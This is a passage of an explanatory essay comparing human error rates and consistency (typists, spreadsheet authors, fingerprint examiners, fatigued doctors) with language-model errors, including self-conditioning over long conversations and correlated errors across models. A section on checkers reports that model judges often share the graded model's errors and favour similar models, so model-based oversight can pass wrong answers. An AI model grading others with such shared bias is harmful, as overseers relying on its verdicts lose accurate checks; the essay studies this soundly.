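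The scores also treat all unqualified wrong answers alike, whether or not the model had the fact stored. A developer who wants to correct the errors needs to tell the two cases apart, because reasoning or rephrasing may help with a stored fact, while a missing fact has to be supplied. The developer can record the difference in behaviour by noting which errors disappear when the model reasons first, when the wording changes or when the user supplies a document, without deciding whether the model knows the fact.

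## How human slips, fatigue and inconsistency compare

People who argue about whether language models err like humans often don't examine how humans err. Researchers have measured human error for over a century, and people seem to make more errors, and notice fewer of them, than most of us would guess.

Copy typing is a good source of plain slips because the intended text is in front of the typist. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. Their finished text had an average character error rate of 1.17%, but they had already corrected other errors, since 6.3% of all keypresses were backspaces or deletes. In a smaller sample of 783 typists, wrong, missing and extra letters came to about 3.1% when corrected errors were included, which suggests that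 typists removed more than half of their errors.

These volunteers came from a website for typing tests, and 72% had taken a typing course. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues ran a similar test with 37,370 people on phones and found an error rate of 2.3% in the finished text. So even typing has no single human error rate.

Errors become more common when an action takes more thought. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, compiled results from writing, programming and spreadsheets. The error rate was 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing a word, and 2% to 5% for a sentence, a line of code or a formula. If each of $N$ formulas is wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the spreadsheet is

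$$1-(1-e)^N$$

If each formula has a 2% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 18% in ten formulas and 87% in 100. People underestimate how fast this chance grows. According to Panko, many think a 5% error rate per formula means only a 15% or 20% chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet.

People are also worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". One programmer inspecting code finds 40% to 60% of the errors, and a group finds 70% to 80%. People almost always miss omissions and other faults in a spreadsheet's overall design. This fits the older observation that mistakes are harder to catch than slips.

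### The same expert seven months later

Most of these figures can't show whether the same person would make the same error again. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 72 professionals. An examiner compares a print like those left accidentally at crime scenes with a clean print from a known person, then decides that they match, that they come from different fingers, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Each examiner judged 25 pairs they had already seen about seven months earlier, without being told that the pairs were repeats.

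The examiners repeated about 90% of their match decisions and about 90% of their non-match decisions, but they repeated their errors much less often. When retested on 226 true matches they had wrongly ruled out, they made the same error in 68 cases (30%) and correctly found the match in only 47 (21%). They called another 97 inconclusive, and in the remaining 14 they judged the print too poor to compare.

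The errors weren't pure chance either. When examiners had not wrongly ruled out a match the first time, they did so on the retest in only 3% of cases. The same error was therefore about ten times as likely after an earlier one. *MortarBench* found corresponding ratios of 3.0 to 10.7 for models answering paired questions about mortgages. The tasks are too different for us to say whether examiners or models are more consistent, and differences in difficulty could account for some of the repeated errors in both tests.

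Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to borderline cases. The quality of the evidence varies continuously, but examiners have to put it into one of a few categories, so a small change in how they read the print can change the decision. This resembles a near-tie between two tokens. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they hadn't rated difficult, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. However, their difficulty ratings didn't predict which false exclusions they would repeat.

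The seven months between judgments account for little of the examiners' inconsistency. When examiners judged twice whether the same print was good enough to identify someone, they agreed with themselves 92% of the time if the judgments were days apart and 90% of the time if they were months apart.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation occasion noise and distinguish it from differences between people. In one of their examples, insurance underwriters who priced the same cases typically differed by 55%, although executives had expected about 10%. That example compares different people, so it is weak evidence of how often one underwriter would change a price.

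### Models that vary less than people

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, found that models varied less than people in two business games. We might expect the reverse if nondeterminism made models unlike people. Nanyang Technological University, where one of the researchers works, writes in its summary, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, that models "often match human accuracy but fail to replicate human noise".

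In the main game, a seller sets a reserve price between 0 and 100, the lowest price at which the item can be sold. If the highest bid reaches it, the buyer pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. Otherwise the seller earns nothing. The researchers compared 40 people from earlier experiments with 40 simulated sellers for each of three models. Each simulated seller had the age, gender and academic background of a real participant. All sellers, human and simulated, played 60 rounds.

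| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |

The models and people earned similar profits in the auction game, but this doesn't show that they set prices equally accurately. Profit depends mostly on the bids, so different prices can earn about the same amount. In standard auction theory, the best reserve price is 42 or 63, depending on the distribution of bids, and it doesn't change with the number of bidders. On average, the models' prices were further from the best price than people's were. The models probably earned as much because they rarely set a price so high that nobody bought, whereas some people set prices as high as 100.

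Some of the human variation is bias rather than noise. People raised their prices as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, although in theory they shouldn't have. This bias widens the spread of prices. The models' prices also rose between one bidder and four, but then levelled off.

The entropy of each seller's prices gives better evidence of inconsistency. There were eight situations, combining four numbers of bidders with two distributions of bids, so a seller who always set the same price in the same situation would have an entropy of at most 3 bits. The most variable people exceeded 4 bits, so they must have set different prices in the same situation, perhaps because they were experimenting. The models rarely exceeded 1.2 bits, which corresponds to little more than two equally common prices.

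The models' results were also repeatable. Feng and colleagues ran each experiment three times at temperature 1, and prices and profits correlated above 0.99 between runs. Results were much the same at lower temperatures. The people played the whole game only once, so the study can't show how closely they would have repeated their own prices.

The second game was the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. People tend to order too few when the profit on each copy is high and too many when it is low. The models in Feng and colleagues' study ordered close to the best quantity. But CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes an experiment in which older models had the same bias as people, often more strongly. In the low-margin game, GPT-4 over-ordered by 70% more than people did. It would calculate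 the right quantity and then change it to manage risk, even in a version where every order was sure to make a profit.

When demand was most volatile, those models kept changing their orders in response to the latest figure, while people did so less than 40% of the time. Language models therefore don't always have low noise, and those that do can still have a large bias.

### Tired doctors and long conversations

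Fatigue is one of the clearest differences between people and programs. Landrigan and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors*, measured its effect in a randomised trial in intensive care. First-year doctors worked either a traditional schedule, in which every other shift lasted at least 24 hours, or one with no more than 16 hours of continuous work and fewer hours per week. They made 36% more serious medical errors on the traditional schedule. The rate of serious medication errors was 99.7 per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 82.5 on the shorter one, and the rate of serious diagnostic errors was 18.6 compared with 3.3.

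The trial changed both the length of the shifts and the total hours, so it can't separate their effects. Laboratory studies support the general conclusion, though. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites an analysis of 60 studies in which performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours without sleep. But if the traditional schedule produced 136 errors for every 100 on the shorter one, about three quarters of the errors on the traditional schedule would probably have happened even without the longer hours.

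Fatigue also makes a person's errors cluster. Suppose a doctor gets 2% of decisions wrong when rested and 10% when tired, and is tired half the time. The average error rate is 6%. But five sixths of the errors happen when the doctor is tired, so the chance of an error on another decision made in the same state is

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 2\% \approx 8.7\%$$

A tired doctor may make several errors in one shift, so a hospital that notices one has a reason to check the doctor's other decisions from that shift. A model doesn't tire from one conversation to the next, because each starts from the same trained network. A fault can still persist across conversations, for instance if the provider has switched to a less precise version of the model.

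But errors can build up within one long conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

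All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn then fell. Within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its conversations. If accuracy had stayed constant at $p$, the number of turns a model could complete without an error half the time would have been

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is about 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. Their experiment also shows its limits, since accuracy didn't stay constant.

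To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones of their own. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation mattered. Accuracy fell further when they inserted errors, and more errors lowered it more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 correct turns but still did worse after wrong ones. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues the pattern when its history is full of errors.

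The loss of accuracy with length looks a little like fatigue, since it happens even without an earlier error. Self-conditioning is different because it requires one. Chakrabarti's finding that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely may be another example of self-conditioning. Both effects depend on the text in the conversation, so a user can avoid them by starting a new conversation, without the sleep a tired doctor would need.

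Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering avoided self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't look back at those answers in their reasoning. Removing earlier turns reduced the problem in models that didn't reason, but telling a model to check its own work didn't fully solve it. Sinha and colleagues contrast the models with people, who usually improve with practice, but they didn't test people on the task, and a person adding numbers for 100 turns might improve for a while and then get bored.

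### Clusters, difficulty and confidence

These results allow a better test of Schneier and Sanders's claims that model errors don't cluster, have little to do with difficulty and are stated as confidently as right answers.

Model errors cluster. They become more common late in some conversations and after earlier errors. On the business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues repeated 20 times, a model could solve some tasks every time and others hardly ever. When Claude Opus 4.6 tried to prove Euclid's propositions three times each, it failed twice on more of them than chance would predict. Starting a new conversation removes the clustering caused by earlier text, but a model will still tend to fail on the same questions.

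Both people and models also make more errors on harder tasks. Euclid's longer proofs went wrong more often than his shorter ones, models recall rare facts less well than popular ones, and longer sums produce more errors. But people can't always predict which tasks are hard for a model. In LeGris and colleagues' study of grid puzzles, for instance, people and models often struggled with different puzzles. This may be why model errors seem random to people.

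Schneier and Sanders say that people's mistakes come at the edge of their knowledge, but this is also too simple, because people make slips in work they know well. Panko warns against inspecting only the hard parts of a spreadsheet, because it usually has far more easy ones. If a person writes 90 easy formulas with an error rate of 2% and ten hard ones with a rate of 10%, the easy formulas will contain 1.8 errors on average and the hard ones 1.0. A reviewer who checks only the hard formulas will therefore miss most of the errors.

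The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim about confidence, that models make many but not all of their errors with great certainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, two models expressed much more doubt when the instructions invited it. Recent agents also state confidence closer to their average success rate than older ones did. People judge their own errors poorly too. They are unaware of most of them and, according to Panko, overestimate their ability to find them. Typists corrected many of their errors, but some of those they left must have looked right to them.

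### When checkers share their errors

Organisations deal with human error partly by having someone else check the work. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same errors. Suppose three checkers each get 10% of cases wrong and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

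If three people each err 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If they always err together, it stays at 10%. If exactly two of them are wrong whenever anyone is, the majority's error rate rises to 15%, even though each person still errs only 10% of the time.

Fingerprint examiners' errors partly overlap. In the first test, the 72 examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. If a second examiner made errors independently at the same rate, both would wrongly rule out about 0.8% of true matches. Ulery and colleagues estimate 1.7%, since some pairs are hard for everyone. They estimate that the same examiner, looking again months later, would wrongly rule out 2.7% both times. A second examiner therefore catches more errors than a second look by the first, but both catch most of them.

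Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) studied the same choice with numerical guesses. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. When the second guess came immediately, the improvement was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have added. After three weeks, it was about a third. If two guesses are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the squared error by

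$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9 the error falls by only 5%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it falls by 25%. People who are asked again immediately may remember their first answer and stay close to it. A model in a new conversation has no memory of its first answer, so asking it again is more like asking a person again after three weeks. But any bias from its training remains.

A second model may be a weaker check than a second person, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong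 options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The questions may explain part of this agreement. People and models alike often pick one wrong option more than the others. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so their results don't show that models share errors more than people do.

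The figure of 60% also doesn't mean that two models are wrong on the same questions 60% of the time, because it counts only questions that both got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions. It compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement to expect from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

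$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.813. If they in fact give the same answer to 90% of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.46. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure uses the probability of each option, not just the chosen answer.)

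Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. On both tests, the more accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't establish a cause, and newer models may differ.

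Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. If the judge makes the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family, which got 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions. For Llama 3.1-70B, the figures were 67% and 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

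This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a Llama model seldom shared the errors a Qwen model kept repeating. But Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted questions that Llama answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions also allow only a few wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong have a good chance of picking the same one. A second model can therefore be a useful check on a factual question with many possible wrong answers, but a poor one on a test where both models tend to pick the same wrong option.

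Kim and colleagues also simulated companies that use language models to choose which applicants to interview. Each company interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 companies ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since 20 perfect judges with the same job to fill would reject the same three quarters. The simulation shows that adding companies gives an applicant fewer real second chances than it seems to.

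### What a fair comparison has to fix

A researcher who wants to know whether a model is less consistent than a person needs to compare repeated runs of the model with repeated answers from one person. Differences between people correspond to differences between models. In the auction game, Feng and colleagues compared 40 people with 40 profiles given to the same model. This is a sensible way to test whether the model can stand in for a group, but the people would have differed from one another even if each had been perfectly consistent. Testing the same person twice also requires a gap between the tests, or the person may remember their earlier answers.

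The time allowed can matter more than who does the task. Panko notes that people make more errors when they rush. In a version of the adding task with several words per turn, Sinha and colleagues found that large models answering directly couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once, while GPT-5, which reasoned first, handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. We learn little about either people or models by comparing a model's immediate answer with the work of a person who had an hour and a notepad, or a person's first guess with a model's long reasoning.

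People and models should also have the same chance to check their work. Typists had an error rate of about 3.1% including the errors they corrected, and 1.17% counting only those they left. The first figure is the better match for a model that can't revise its answer, and the second for one that can. Published proofs have usually been through several drafts and a referee, so their error rate isn't a fair standard for a model's first draft.

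Counting errors isn't enough if some do much more harm than others. In the original test, 169 fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches but declared a false match in only 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people. A false match can send an innocent person to prison, so a model with a lower overall error rate could still be more dangerous if more of its errors were false matches. In medicine, *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* separates errors that could have caused harm from those that did. This distinction matters for the trial of doctors' schedules, which, according to *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, was too small to establish whether long shifts led to more preventable injuries, although the figures suggested they did.

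The choice of human baseline can change the result of the comparison. The fastest tenth of typists had an error rate of 0.71% in their finished text, and the slowest tenth had a rate of 1.78%. A model with an error rate of 1% would be worse than the first group and better than the second. People also rarely work alone when errors are serious. The fingerprint examiners decided alone, but a forensic laboratory may have a second examiner verify a result before reporting it. A model that is more accurate than a single examiner could still be less accurate than the laboratory.
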